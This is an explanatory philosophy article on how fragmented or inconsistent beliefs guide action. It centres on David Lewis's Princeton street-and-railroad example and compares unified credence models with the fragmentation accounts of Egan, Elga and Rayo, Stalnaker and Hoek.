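# Which belief guides an action when a person's beliefs conflict

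## How can someone hold beliefs that would lead to incompatible actions?

A person can hold several beliefs that cannot all be true and act on each of them without noticing the conflict. Philosophers of mind and action ask what such a person believes, and which belief guides a particular action. In the best-known example, from *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis reported that he had once held three beliefs about Princeton, the New Jersey town where he taught: that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

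Lewis's three beliefs are inconsistent even with the word "roughly" in them, because he said that he meant "to within 20 degrees". If directions are measured clockwise from due north, the belief about the street puts it between 70 and 110 degrees, and the belief about the railroad puts the tracks within 20 degrees of due north. Even at their closest, with the street at 70 degrees and the tracks at 20, the two directions differ by 50 degrees, while the belief that they are parallel allows a difference of at most 20. The inconsistency is not borderline, since "roughly" would have to mean at least "to within 30 degrees" before all three beliefs could be true. Yet any two of them are consistent with each other.

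Lewis eventually put these beliefs together and came to think that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest. On this new view, his earlier beliefs about their directions were each off by about 45 degrees, but he had been right that the two were parallel.

Lewis told the story while arguing about logic. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so a person with inconsistent beliefs would seem to have to believe everything. Relevant logicians reject that rule because they want an argument's premises to bear on its conclusion. One defence of their position starts from the observation that an almanac, a data bank or a person's beliefs may include both a sentence and its negation without including everything. Lewis agreed, and offered himself as "the repository of a mildly inconsistent corpus", but he thought this had nothing to do with relevance. He said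 that he had held each of the three beliefs but had never believed their conjunction, because his beliefs had split into fragments that came into action in different situations. He did not write about what he did while he held them, such as which way he pointed or walked.

### What it is for a belief to guide an action

To infer what Lewis might have done from his beliefs, we need an account of how beliefs affect action. Here, a belief guides an action when, together with the agent's desires, it leads the agent to act in a way that would satisfy those desires if the belief were true.

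The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening. Anyone who knows this will expect him to stay away. If he longed to see Sally instead, he would go to the party because of the same belief. If he wanted to avoid her but thought she was abroad, that desire would give him no reason to stay home. We can't predict much about what Jay will do from his belief or his desire alone. His belief guides him whether or not it is true. If he misheard and Sally is in fact abroad, he will still stay home unnecessarily because he believes she will be at the party.

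The word "leads" in the definition matters because a belief guides an action only if it helps produce that action. An action can easily suit someone's desires if a certain belief is true, even though the belief had nothing to do with the action. Suppose that Jay falls asleep on the sofa before the party starts. Staying in would suit him if Sally were at the party, but his belief about Sally is not why he is at home.

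Most later writers use an image from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In a paper written in 1929 and published after his death, Ramsey (1931) described a belief "of the primary sort" as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". He contrasted such beliefs with general claims like "all men are mortal", which cover any number of cases that nobody will ever meet, and which he took to be rules for judging the cases we do meet. He thought an endless map would be useless, because the traveller would arrive long before needing the far end of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) connects the image with the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce, whom Ramsey had read closely and who held that beliefs "guide our actions".

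The map image suits the definition because a map explains a traveller's route only to someone who also knows where the traveller wants to go. People also follow a bad map as confidently as a good one, at least until they run into something it gets wrong.

### Having information and being able to use it

A person can also have information and fail to use it. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) argue that information can be accessible, which they define as "immediately available", for one purpose and inaccessible for another. Their example is the "reverse" phone books that computer hackers prized in the early 1980s, which listed subscribers by number instead of by name. A hacker who had only a number could look up the subscriber's name, call the number, and use the name to win the trust of whoever answered. The ordinary directory contained the same listings, but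 he would have had to read through hundreds of pages to find the name.

A person can remember a fact when asked one question but not when asked another. Elga and Rayo describe a man called Jack, who occasionally sees a neighbour named Beatrice Ogden from apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. But when asked who lives in 23-H, he struggles and cannot come up with the name. He could correctly redirect a letter addressed to her, but he could not call to her by name from outside 23-H. It seems wrong to say that he lacks the information, and equally wrong to say only that he has it.

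Elga and Rayo count false information as information, so Lewis's mistakes about Princeton can be accessible to him just as Jack's correct memory is accessible to Jack. They also leave open how the information becomes ready for use. In an analogy they borrow from Parikh, a customer who wants a book quickly does not care whether the seller keeps copies in a warehouse or prints one when the order arrives. Similarly, someone may be able to use information at once without having stored it explicitly beforehand.

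Accessibility explains much of how someone can be in Lewis's position. Jack can use a single piece of information to answer one question but not another. Lewis needs only to have one piece of information available on the street and a different one available by the railroad. If neither situation makes him consider both together with his belief that the street and railroad are parallel, nothing forces him to notice the inconsistency. A person who never had to combine the three beliefs could hold them indefinitely. This sketch does not explain why the information is divided that way.

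### What Lewis would do in Princeton

Lewis described no behaviour, so Andy Egan added some hypothetical examples in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021). In Egan's version, if someone asks Lewis which way is north while he is walking along Nassau Street, he points at right angles to the street. If someone asks him on the train, he points along the tracks. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the railroad run parallel, and he sets off at right angles to them to get from one to the other.

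The table compares this behaviour with what would suit Lewis's desires on two consistent pictures of the town, one where the street and the railroad both run east-west and one where they both run north-south. The comparison assumes that he wants to answer honestly and to get where he is going.

| Situation | If both run east-west | If both run north-south | What Egan's Lewis does |
|---|---|---|---|
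| Someone on Nassau Street asks him for north | Point across the street | Point along the street | Points across the street |
| Someone on the train asks him for north | Point across the tracks | Point along the tracks | Points along the tracks |
| He wants to walk from the street to the railroad | Leave the street at right angles | Leave the street at right angles | Leaves the street at right angles |

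On the street, Lewis behaves like someone who thinks that the street and the railroad run east-west, so he would point across the street to show north. On the train, he behaves like someone who thinks that they run north-south, so he would point along the railway. He can do both, at different times. But the two pictures would lead him to incompatible actions in the same place with the same desire. If he stood on Nassau Street and wanted to answer honestly, one picture would lead him to point north across the street and the other to point north along it, and he cannot do both at once.

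Lewis would take the same walk to the railroad on either picture, so the walk does not show which way he thought the street and the railroad ran. It does support the claim that he believed them to be parallel. Suppose he had kept his beliefs about their compass directions but dropped the belief that they were parallel. He would then have pictured them crossing at roughly right angles. To reach the tracks, he would have followed Nassau Street to the crossing, since leaving the street at right angles would only have taken him alongside the railroad. In a related observation about his own version of the case, Egan says that the belief that they are parallel is "always on", whereas each compass belief guides only some of what Lewis does.

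How an observer describes the action also matters. Suppose Lewis gives a visitor directions to the railroad. If he waves an arm and tells the visitor to walk straight away from the street, nobody can tell which compass belief he is using. But if he tells the visitor to head south, he must be using the belief that the street runs east-west, because if it ran north-south, the railroad would lie to its east or west.

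Even Lewis's pointing is evidence of what he believes only if we assume we know what he wants. If he wished to mislead his questioner, he might point along Nassau Street precisely because he thought it ran east-west. When he answers honestly, he still relies on more than his belief about the street, which leaves him two directions at right angles to it, north and south. In Egan's telling, he points towards where he thinks Montgomery, New Jersey, is, so he relies on a belief about Montgomery as well. Ramsey's map was a single belief, but people need more than one belief to steer by. The belief about the street is therefore only one of several things that guided the pointing. There is still a decent reason to single it out, because if Lewis believed instead that the street ran north-south, and still wanted to answer honestly, he would point along the street instead of across it.

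### Two questions and two kinds of case

People easily confuse the question of what Lewis believed about the direction of Nassau Street with the question of which of his beliefs produced this particular act of pointing. The two questions call for different evidence. We would need to consider everything he was disposed to do, say and think, on the train as well as on the street, to say what he believed, whereas explaining the pointing means looking at a single event and what led up to it.

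Answering one of these questions may not answer the other. Even if Lewis pointed across Nassau Street on Monday because he believed it runs east-west, it doesn't follow that he believed this without qualification. On Tuesday, on the train, he pointed as someone would who thinks that the street and the railroad both run north-south. Similarly, even if Lewis is right that he believed all three things, that doesn't settle which of them he was relying on when he walked from the street to the station.

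The difficulty of identifying which belief produced an action depends a good deal on the kind of case. In a conflict case, two of an agent's beliefs would lead to different actions. Lewis on Nassau Street is one example. Egan gives a more ordinary one, from a friend in graduate school. The friend is watching a film on television during a thunderstorm when the power goes out. The friend thinks, in effect, "I can't watch the film any more, so I'll check my email", and goes upstairs to turn on the computer. Nothing happens, and the friend is embarrassed in a way that would make no sense for someone who hadn't known that computers need electricity.

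Egan argues that going upstairs was deliberate and goal-directed, so the friend's beliefs and desires should explain it. A belief that the computer was likely to work would explain it. But the friend also believed that the power to the house was out, that the computer drew on the same supply, and that it would not run without it. Anyone who had the same desire to read email and acted on those beliefs would have stayed downstairs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) similarly says that when a chess player overlooks an easy checkmate, the problem is "one of access, not ignorance".

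Lewis had settled opinions about the directions of both Nassau Street and the railroad, and he would have answered a direct question about either without hesitation. In the power cut example, someone might doubt that Egan's friend ever believed, even for a minute, that the computer would work, and might say that the friend just failed to think. Egan would reply that this leaves the trip upstairs without a belief to explain it, but the case for a positive belief is still weaker here than it is for Lewis.

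In a same-action case, two of an agent's beliefs would each have led to the action that the agent performed. Suppose a woman who usually takes the train to work takes the bus instead. She wants to arrive on time, and she believes both that the train drivers are on strike and that engineers have closed the line for repairs. Either belief would have been enough to make her take the bus. These beliefs are consistent, but she would have caught the same bus if she had held contradictory ones, believing one neighbour who said that today's only train had left early and another who said that the railway had cancelled it. Whether beliefs are inconsistent is therefore a separate question from whether they would lead to different actions. Lewis's walk from the street to the railroad also shows this, since his opposite pictures of the town both lead to it.

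When a person's beliefs would lead to incompatible actions, the action is evidence of which belief guided it. An observer who knows that Egan's friend wants to read email, and sees the friend climb the stairs, can infer that the belief that the computer has no power didn't guide the climb. But watching the woman at the bus stop doesn't show whether her belief about the strike or her belief that the line is closed guided her, because either would lead her to take the bus. Persuading her that the strike is over wouldn't settle the question, because her belief that the line is closed would still lead her to take the bus.

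## Can one set of beliefs and desires explain what such a person does?

On most formal theories of belief and choice, a single set of beliefs would explain everything Lewis does at a given time. Egan calls such a description a unified model, and it usually takes one of three forms.

One way to represent a person's beliefs is as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The set contains every world Lewis has not ruled out, and he believes whatever is true in all of them. Another is as a consistent set of propositions, usually one that includes everything that follows logically from its members. The third is as a credence function, which gives each proposition a number from 0 to 1 and obeys the rules of probability. To predict a choice from credences, a theorist also needs utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent values each outcome. The agent should choose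 the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that it will happen.

All three are attractive because one belief can explain many actions that look unrelated. If we learn that Lewis thinks Nassau Street runs east-west, we can predict how he will point to north, how he will sketch the town, and which pavement he will expect to be shaded at noon. Lai (2025) notes in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* that epistemic logic, Bayesian epistemology and decision theory all work with this unified picture. We also ordinarily make sense of people this way. Schwarz, in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, considers a man who says he is a vegetarian while eating a steak. Schwarz would first suspect that the man means something odd by "vegetarian", and would say that his beliefs are divided only if every simpler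 reading failed.

None of the three forms fits Lewis as he described himself. His three beliefs about Princeton can't all be true, so the set of possible worlds would have to be empty. Every proposition is trivially true throughout an empty set, so he would believe everything, which is the result he wanted to avoid. A consistent set of propositions can't include all three beliefs either. Credences don't fit either, because at most two of the three beliefs are true in any possible world, so his credences in them can't add up to more than 2. Lewis is always sure that the street and the railroad are parallel, so his credence in that is about 1. That leaves about 1 to divide between the belief that the street runs east-west and the belief that the tracks run north-south, so he can be confident of one only by doubting the other.

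### Perhaps he is unsure

People who are unsure hesitate and look things up. Lewis does neither, so a compromise that gives him a credence of 0.5 in each does not fit his behavior.

Suppose that he has a map in his pocket when someone on Nassau Street asks him which way north is. Pointing correctly is worth 1 to him and pointing wrongly is worth 0. Checking the map first guarantees that he will be right, but the bother subtracts 0.2, so checking is worth 0.8. If his credence that the street runs east-west is 0.5, pointing at once has an expected utility of only 0.5 in either direction, and he should check the map. If his credence is 0.95, pointing across the street has an expected utility of 0.95, and he should leave the map in his pocket. With these utilities, he will point without checking only if his credence in one of the directions is above 0.8.

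Egan's Lewis simply points, both on the street and on the train. To explain this with a single credence function, we would need to give him a credence above 0.8 that the street runs east-west and above 0.8 that the tracks run north-south. His credence that both are true would then have to be above 0.6, which leaves less than 0.4 for the street and the tracks being parallel. Someone who doubted that much that they were parallel would not confidently set off at right angles to one to reach the other.

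The result depends on how much utility a person loses by checking the map. If the loss were more than 0.5, a person with a credence of 0.5 would guess instead. But a guesser has no reason to favour pointing across the street on one occasion and along the tracks on the other, as Lewis does every time.

Elga and Rayo make the same objection using the example of a witness to a crime. Whenever the police ask her to pick the culprit out of a lineup, she confidently chooses men with thin, bearded faces. When she works with a sketch artist, she just as confidently produces a fat face without a beard. If she were merely uncertain about the beard, she would waver or decline to answer.

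A unified model with coherent credences not only represents Lewis as too doubtful but can also represent someone who really is ignorant as too sure, and so fail to explain why they would seek information. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine that Dr Watson has seconds to solve a hard logic problem before a bomb goes off, and that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note is plainly sensible. But the standard rules of probability give every logical truth a credence of 1, so Watson would already be certain of the answer and would gain nothing by looking.

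### Perhaps he has one inconsistent body of belief

We might therefore keep the single body of belief but stop requiring it to be consistent. A set of propositions could include all three of Lewis's beliefs, and a credence function could break the rules of probability. A theorist who represents beliefs with possible worlds could add impossible worlds, in which some contradictions are true.

Egan replies that this hardly helps, because it gets Lewis's behaviour wrong. If such beliefs guided Lewis, he would do whatever would suit his desires if Nassau Street both did and did not run east-west. It is hard to see what that would be, but Lewis does not do it. He doesn't give up, choose directions at random or study unusual geometry before walking to the station. He behaves in two orderly ways, each of which would suit his desires in a possible town, and believing in a single impossible town would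 explain neither.

Elga and Rayo add a second witness, who chooses beardless men from lineups and describes bearded ones to the sketch artist. We could say that each witness believes the culprit had a beard and also believes that he had none. Since this is equally true of both, it can't explain why they behave in opposite ways. We could explain the difference by adding that the first witness relies on one belief in lineups and on the other with the artist, but then we give up the idea that one body of belief guides everything she does.

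Impossible worlds seem no better suited to cases in which someone fails to draw an obvious conclusion from what they already know. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, asks what a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate had in mind. It does not seem to have been an impossible situation in which the opponent's bishop could not move, or one in which moving it posed no threat, since the player knew what the bishop could do.

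There is a further difficulty for anyone who wants credences to be only a little incoherent. Watson may fail to see the answer to a hard problem, but he would be irrational to think it more likely to be sunny and windy than to be sunny. So we might require his credences to respect every obvious entailment: if A obviously entails B, his credence in B must be at least as high as his credence in A. Elga and Rayo show that this asks for far too much. A long proof is a chain of obvious steps from A₁ to Aₙ, and if q is his credence function, the requirement gives

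q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ).

Watson's credence in the conclusion must then be at least as high as his credence in the starting point, however hard it is to see that the conclusion follows. A single credence function can't fit all the obvious steps and still leave him in doubt about the conclusion. This argument is about logic problems and doesn't bear directly on street directions, but it shows that "drop consistency, within reason" is harder to follow than it sounds.

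### Perhaps he keeps changing his mind

A unified model describes a person at a single time, so it allows Lewis to believe one thing on the street and another on the train. Rowbottom (2007) suggested in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief* that some people who seem to be in two minds have a degree of belief that is "highly sensitive to changes in context". This is known as the shifting view.

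Rowbottom's later paper *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* describes two ways in which this could happen. First, the person's information may change. Rowbottom uses the example of Kaipeng, from Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, who sincerely agrees with the Stoics that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. Rowbottom supposes that Kaipeng's degree of belief that death is bad is 0.1 on the assumption that he is not about to die and 0.9 on the assumption that he is. When Kaipeng reaches the battlefield, he concludes that death is close, and his degree of belief that death is bad rises to 0.9. Second, a mood or a fear may change the degree of belief without any new information. Antonio, for example, might believe in God when he is full of wonder at a birth, have no firm view when he is calm, and be an atheist when the church gossips have annoyed him.

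We can describe Lewis in the same way. Perhaps his credence that the street and the railroad run east-west is 0.95 given that he is on Nassau Street and 0.05 given that he is on the train. He would then change his mind whenever he boarded. But sitting on a train is no evidence about which way a street runs. Egan allows unified theorists to use different credences at different times only if some plausible series of updates leads from the earlier ones to the later ones, and it is hard to think of one here. Rowbottom accepts that some shifts are irrational. But if we say that, we can no longer use the ordinary rules for responding to evidence to work out what Lewis will believe next, and have to discover it place by place.

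Elga and Rayo raise a different objection, about the person's state of mind before anything prompts the change. Jack can place Beatrice Ogden when he hears her name but can't name the person in 23-H. On the shifting view, he might not believe that she lives there until someone asks how he knows her. The view then has to explain why he can answer so easily when a stranger could not. If nothing in his earlier state of mind explains this, his memories were not part of his state of mind, which is hard to accept. The alternative is that he had a memory that became a belief when he heard the question. But then a full description of Jack has to include which memories he can recall in response to which questions, which brings back the relativity to situations that the shifting view was supposed to avoid.

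Rowbottom does have an answer to the question of what was there beforehand. He thinks people have degrees of belief, which he calls inactive, on assumptions they are not currently making. Lewis on the train would already have his credence of 0.95 on the assumption that he is on Nassau Street. But a list of such credences, with one entry for each place, is very close to what the defenders of fragmentation want, and much of the remaining disagreement is over whether to call the inactive entries beliefs.

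The views differ more clearly when someone seems to be guided in two ways at the same moment. Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose snap judgments are biased against black students. She might undervalue a black student's essay on equality while agreeing with its conclusion. Rowbottom replies that her degree of belief could be fluctuating quickly, and that observers would find it very hard to distinguish this from a stable mixture of dispositions. He may be right, but this shows only that rapid shifting is possible. If nobody can detect the changes, they give us no reason to prefer the shifting view for a case like hers.

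### Perhaps his desires change

So far we have assumed that Lewis always wants to answer honestly. If we drop that assumption, we can keep his beliefs fixed and let his desires vary.

Rowbottom's 2007 paper describes a prankster who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. He skates carefully but warns nobody, because he would love to see someone fall in.

Similarly, Lewis might always believe that the street and the railroad run east-west. He helps people who ask for north on Nassau Street and misleads those who ask on the train, so he points across the street and along the tracks. Or he might always believe that they run north-south, and mislead people on the street instead. Both stories fit all of his pointing, and so does the original one, in which he is always honest and his beliefs differ from place to place.

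The calculation about the map in Lewis's pocket ruled out a credence of 0.5 only because it assumed that a correct answer was worth the same to him whichever way the street ran. Suppose instead that he cares far more about being right if the street runs east-west. The table compares the two descriptions of him on Nassau Street. In both, checking the map subtracts 0.2 from his utility.

| Option | Credence 0.95 in east-west; a correct answer is worth 1 either way | Credence 0.5 in east-west; a correct answer is worth 1.9 if the street runs east-west and 0.1 if it runs north-south |
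|---|---|---|
| Point across the street | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 |
| Point along the street | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Check the map, then point | 0.95 + 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.95 + 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

The two columns match for every option, so we can't tell from a man's choice among the three whether he is confident and has ordinary desires or is undecided and has peculiar ones. If the peculiar desires are reversed on the train, a constant credence of 0.5 also explains what he does there. This works because expected utility multiplies credences by values, so a theorist can lower one and raise the other to compensate.

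So we can't infer a person's goals from an action without assuming something about the person's beliefs. Lewis's pointing on the train looks like an attempt to deceive if we think he believes the tracks run east-west, but it looks helpful if we think he believes they run north-south.

Further behaviour can help us tell whether Lewis is deceiving people or honestly mistaken. We could watch him when he has nobody to mislead. If he gets off the train and wants to walk north, he will cross the tracks if he is a deceiver who thinks they run east-west, and walk alongside them if he is an honest man who thinks they run north-south. We could also show him an accurate map. If he was mistaken, he will be surprised and will point differently afterwards, whereas a deceiver has no reason to start being helpful.

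Another test is betting, which Ramsey proposed as a way to measure degrees of belief. Suppose we offer Lewis a ticket that pays 1 if the street runs east-west. With a credence of 0.95 he should pay up to 0.95 for it, and with a credence of 0.5 he should pay no more than 0.5. The bet separates the two columns of the table only if the prize is worth as much to him whichever way the street runs. A defender of the peculiar desires could also deny that he values the prize equally in both cases.

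Still, the assumptions we need about Lewis's desires are modest, and the defender has to invent another strange desire for each new test. Schwitzgebel makes the related point that we may sometimes excuse people's failure to act as their beliefs would lead us to expect, as we do with the prankster, but if we could excuse every failure, we could credit anyone with any belief. Nothing in Egan's story suggests that Lewis starts wanting to lie when he boards a train, although people do want different things in different places, and Elga and Rayo's later paper allows both an agent's values and credences to vary with the situation.

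### Perhaps only one of the patterns comes from belief

The last way to keep a unified model is to say that beliefs explain only part of what the person does. Egan says that if one credence function explains one pattern of behaviour and an incompatible one explains another, the unified theorist has to choose one function and say that the behaviour it doesn't explain isn't really guided by belief.

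This seems unpromising for Lewis, because he gives the same kind of sincere, considered answer in both places. It is more tempting for Schwitzgebel's forgetful driver, Ben, who reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed but drives towards it the next morning anyway. Perhaps Ben never stopped believing that the bridge was closed, and he drove that way out of habit or because of what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an alief, an automatic and associative state that can work against belief. Egan resists this explanation for his friend in the power cut, because he thinks the friend went upstairs deliberately. Whether it is right for Ben depends on how much of a person's behaviour must reflect a belief for the person to hold it, and philosophers disagree about that.

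### What unified models are still good for

Egan does not think philosophers should abandon unified models, which work well as long as the person's beliefs agree on the matter in question. An observer can use either picture of the town to predict how Lewis will walk from the street to the railroad, and one who will only ever meet him on Nassau Street can safely treat him as believing that it runs east-west. Lai reports the common complaint that unified models idealise human thinking too much, but an idealisation can still be accurate over a limited range.

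Elga and Rayo build this into their own theory. On their rule, an agent should maximise expected utility relative to the credences that go with the agent's situation. If the same credences go with every situation, this is the standard rule, so a unified agent is a special case. Giving up the unified model in general also has a drawback, as Egan admits. Philosophers have worked out in great detail how a unified body of belief should change in response to new evidence, but they have barely started on how a divided one should.

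## How do fragmentation theories match beliefs to actions?

Fragmentation theories start from Lewis's own explanation that his beliefs about Princeton had split into fragments, which were active in different situations. Lewis placed the belief about Nassau Street in one fragment and the belief about the railroad in another. The belief that the street and the railroad ran parallel belonged to both, so the fragments overlapped, but each was consistent on its own.

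On his account, a person believes something if at least one of their fragments includes or implies it. No single fragment included all three of his beliefs or implied that all three were true, so he never believed their conjunction. Neither fragment therefore contained a contradiction from which everything would follow.

Lewis said he kept out of trouble by "not reasoning from mixtures of fragments". If we ignore the word "roughly", as Egan does, then on the street Lewis could reason that Nassau Street runs east-west, that the railroad runs parallel to it, and that the railroad must therefore run east-west too, because both premises come from one fragment. He could not reason that the street and the railroad must cross at right angles, because he would need both his belief about the street's direction and his belief about the railroad's direction, and those were never active together.

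Lewis was inclined to think that ordinary logic applies without restriction inside each fragment. If so, he had more beliefs about Princeton than the three he listed. One fragment implies that the railroad runs east-west, and the other implies that the street runs north-south, so he had incompatible beliefs about the direction of each. Lewis allowed that we could use a stricter standard, counting only what every fragment includes. By that standard, he believed that the street and the railroad were parallel but had no belief about which way either ran, although he remembered having beliefs about both directions.

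Robert Stalnaker, who developed the approach alongside Lewis, held that a person can have conflicting fragments all the time, rather than one after the other. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, quote Stalnaker's book *Inquiry*, which allows that someone might "be in two stable belief states" at once. Each state is a readiness to behave a certain way in a certain kind of situation, just as a lump of sugar is always ready both to dissolve in water and to burn in a flame. Similarly, Lewis has both pictures of Princeton while he eats lunch at home, though he uses neither. On Rowbottom's shifting view, by contrast, Lewis's degree of belief changes when he boards the train.

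Stalnaker also thought that each of a divided person's actions could be rational. Elga and Rayo quote his remark that each action may serve the person's ends and follow some coherent view of the world, even if "no single conception of the way things are" guides them all. Lewis acts sensibly both on the street and on the train, given the picture he is using in each place.

### Pairing each fragment with what it guides

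We can't predict what Lewis will do from a list of his fragments alone. Egan imagines a counterpart who has the same two pictures of Princeton but uses them the other way round. When asked on Nassau Street which way is north, the counterpart points along the street, and on the train he points across the tracks, so he and Lewis would send a visitor in different directions. Egan borrows an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, who replaces Ramsey's single map with an atlas. To predict a traveller's route, we need to know which page the traveller opens, and when, as well as what is on each page.

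Egan pairs each fragment with the behaviour it guides. A theory can mark out that behaviour by the person's location, the task, the question somebody has asked, or what the person can see and hear. Elga and Rayo's access tables use elicitation conditions, which are types of situation in which the agent has to choose or answer. Each row of a table pairs one condition with the information accessible in it or, in the more exact version, with a credence function.

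Here is a table for Egan's Lewis. As before, a correct answer is worth 1 to him and a wrong one 0. Reaching the railroad is also worth 1.

| Elicitation condition | Credence that both run east-west | Credence that both run north-south | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on Nassau Street asks him for north | 0.95 | 0.05 | Point across the street |
| Someone on the train asks him for north | 0.05 | 0.95 | Point along the tracks |
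| He wants to walk from the street to the railroad | p | 1 − p | Leave the street at right angles |

Elga and Rayo link the table to action with what they call the Fragmented Choice Rule. Let P_c be the credence function in the row for condition c, and let U(a, w) be the value to the agent of taking option a in possible world w. In its simplest form, the expected utility of a in condition c is

EU_c(a) = Σ_w P_c(w) × U(a, w),

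where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. An agent in condition c should choose the option for which this number is highest.

On the street, pointing across it has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, and pointing along it has an expected utility of 0.05. On the train, pointing along the tracks has an expected utility of 0.95. For the walk, the value of p makes no difference, because leaving at right angles gets Lewis to the railroad on either picture, so its expected utility is p + (1 − p) = 1. Each row obeys the ordinary rules of probability, but the rows need not agree with each other. The table can therefore describe a man who is confident enough in both places not to check the map, which no single credence function could do.

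Elga and Rayo do not mean the rows to correspond to separate parts of the brain. They compare the table with an ordinary credence function, which also leaves open how a brain produces the behaviour it describes. Creatures built differently, they point out, could have the same information accessible in the same condition. They want conditions narrow enough to capture most of what the agent rationally does but broad enough to reveal a pattern, since a table with a row for every occasion would only list the behaviour.

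Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, points out that the rule can also be too permissive. He imagines that he has promised to pick up his children from school but keeps writing because the promise has slipped his mind. Staying at his desk has the highest expected utility given the information he is using, so it satisfies the rule. But he ought to have been using the information about the promise. The case of the friend who went upstairs to check email in a power cut is similar. The rule can account for the trip if we suppose that the relevant row gave a high credence to the computer's working, but it cannot explain why the trip was silly.

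### Two witnesses with the same beliefs

Elga and Rayo's example of two witnesses shows how much depends on the way beliefs are paired with actions. The witnesses, a woman and a man, have tables with the same two entries in opposite rows.

| Elicitation condition | Accessible to the woman | Accessible to the man |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the culprit out of a lineup | He had a beard | He had no beard |
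| Helping a sketch artist | He had no beard | He had a beard |

Suppose the police put one bearded man and one clean-shaven man in a lineup, and each witness wants to identify the culprit correctly. If the credence in each entry is 0.95, the woman's expected utility is 0.95 for choosing the bearded man and 0.05 for choosing the clean-shaven man, so the bearded man is her best choice given her credences. The man's best choice is the clean-shaven man. In the artist's office, their best choices are reversed.

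Elga and Rayo imagine the woman at home, not thinking about the crime. Both of her rows still apply to her, because she is still disposed to pick out a bearded man and to describe a beardless one. The table also has gaps. If an officer phones and asks her for a description in words, neither row covers her choice, so we can't tell from them how she will answer. Someone would have to ask her, or find out something about how she remembers faces.

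### Two fragments at work at once

A divided person may change fragments when moving from place to place, like Lewis boarding his train, but can also use different fragments in the same place. Stalnaker described a shrewd chess player who cannot put his knowledge into words. In Egan's version, the player, Ron, plays expert chess in the common room of his house while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games.

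Suppose Ron castles early to protect his king and, as he lets go of the rook, tells the player at the next board that castling early is a waste of a move. Explaining his good play requires one body of belief about chess, and explaining his bad advice requires another, even though both occur at the same time and place. A theory that assigned one fragment to each time or place would therefore get either his play or his advice wrong. Egan concludes that a theory must match a fragment to a kind of behaviour in a kind of circumstance.

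Access tables can handle this because their conditions are choices rather than places. Ron has to choose both what to move and what to say, so two rows apply to him at once. Elga and Rayo's cyclists are similar. To turn right on a bicycle, a rider usually begins by steering slightly left. Every competent rider acts on this information, but few can report it, and most will tell a learner the opposite. A parent riding beside a child could easily steer left to begin a right turn while telling the child to steer right.

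Rowbottom could reply, as he did about Juliet, that Ron's degree of belief switches back and forth. But it would have to change every time Ron went from making a move to making a remark, or back again, all evening.

The tables are harder to apply when a single action belongs to both kinds of behaviour. If Ron makes a move on his own board to show a classmate what to do, he is playing and advising at once, and a mistake will lose him the game. The table needs another row for that choice, and we can't work out what should go in it from either of the existing rows.

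### Beliefs as answers to questions

In an access table, we can write that Lewis uses his east-west picture on the street, but we could just as easily write the reverse. Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, objects that a belief's content then has no bearing on when it will guide anyone. We explain why Mary eats beans every day by saying that she thinks they will keep her healthy. If beliefs guided people only under special conditions, Hoek argues, we should expect Mary to eat beans only when those conditions arise. Elga and Rayo could answer that Mary's belief is accessible in nearly every row, like Lewis's belief that the street and the railroad are parallel. But we would still want a reason why one belief is accessible nearly everywhere and another only on trains.

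Hoek builds on Yalcin's idea that believing something means having an answer to a question. A question, in this sense, sorts the possible worlds into groups. For example, "Which way does Nassau Street run?" puts two worlds in the same group if the street runs the same way in both. An answer selects one or more of the groups. A belief has two parts, a question Q and an answer A, and Hoek proposes that someone who has the belief is disposed to act on A whenever they face a choice that raises Q.

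We can tell which question a choice raises by looking at what its payoffs depend on. Hoek borrows an example in which a dinner guest must choose white, red or rosé wine, and the host will serve chicken, beef or herring. How well each wine will be received depends on the dish, so the choice raises the question "What's for dinner?" The guest will choose according to their answer.

Hoek's main example is a version of Romeo and Juliet with telephones. Juliet comes home to a note about an upset caller, and the only legible part of his number is 6300. She immediately recognises it as Romeo's and goes to his house. Nobody is in, so she finds a phone booth and dials the start of his number, but she cannot remember the last four digits. She faced the question "Whose number ends in 6300?" when she read the note, and "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?" when she tried to call. The answers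 to these questions rule out the same possibilities about Romeo's number, but Juliet has an answer only to the first.

This describes Lewis well, although Hoek does not discuss him at this point. Whether Lewis is correct to point across Nassau Street depends on which way the street runs, and whether he is correct to point along the tracks when on the train depends on which way the tracks run. The walk depends on how the street and the tracks lie relative to each other. Lewis has one answer to each of these questions, and those answers are the three beliefs he originally listed. We don't need to say that his location selects a picture of the whole town.

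The two descriptions make different predictions about a case Lewis never mentioned. Suppose someone asks him on Nassau Street for the compass direction of the railroad. If being on the street activates the whole east-west picture, he will say that the railroad runs east-west. If the question determines which belief guides him, he will say north-south, just as he would on the train. Elga and Rayo could write a row for either answer, so neither would refute them, but his answer would show whether the active fragment depends on where he is or on what he is asked.

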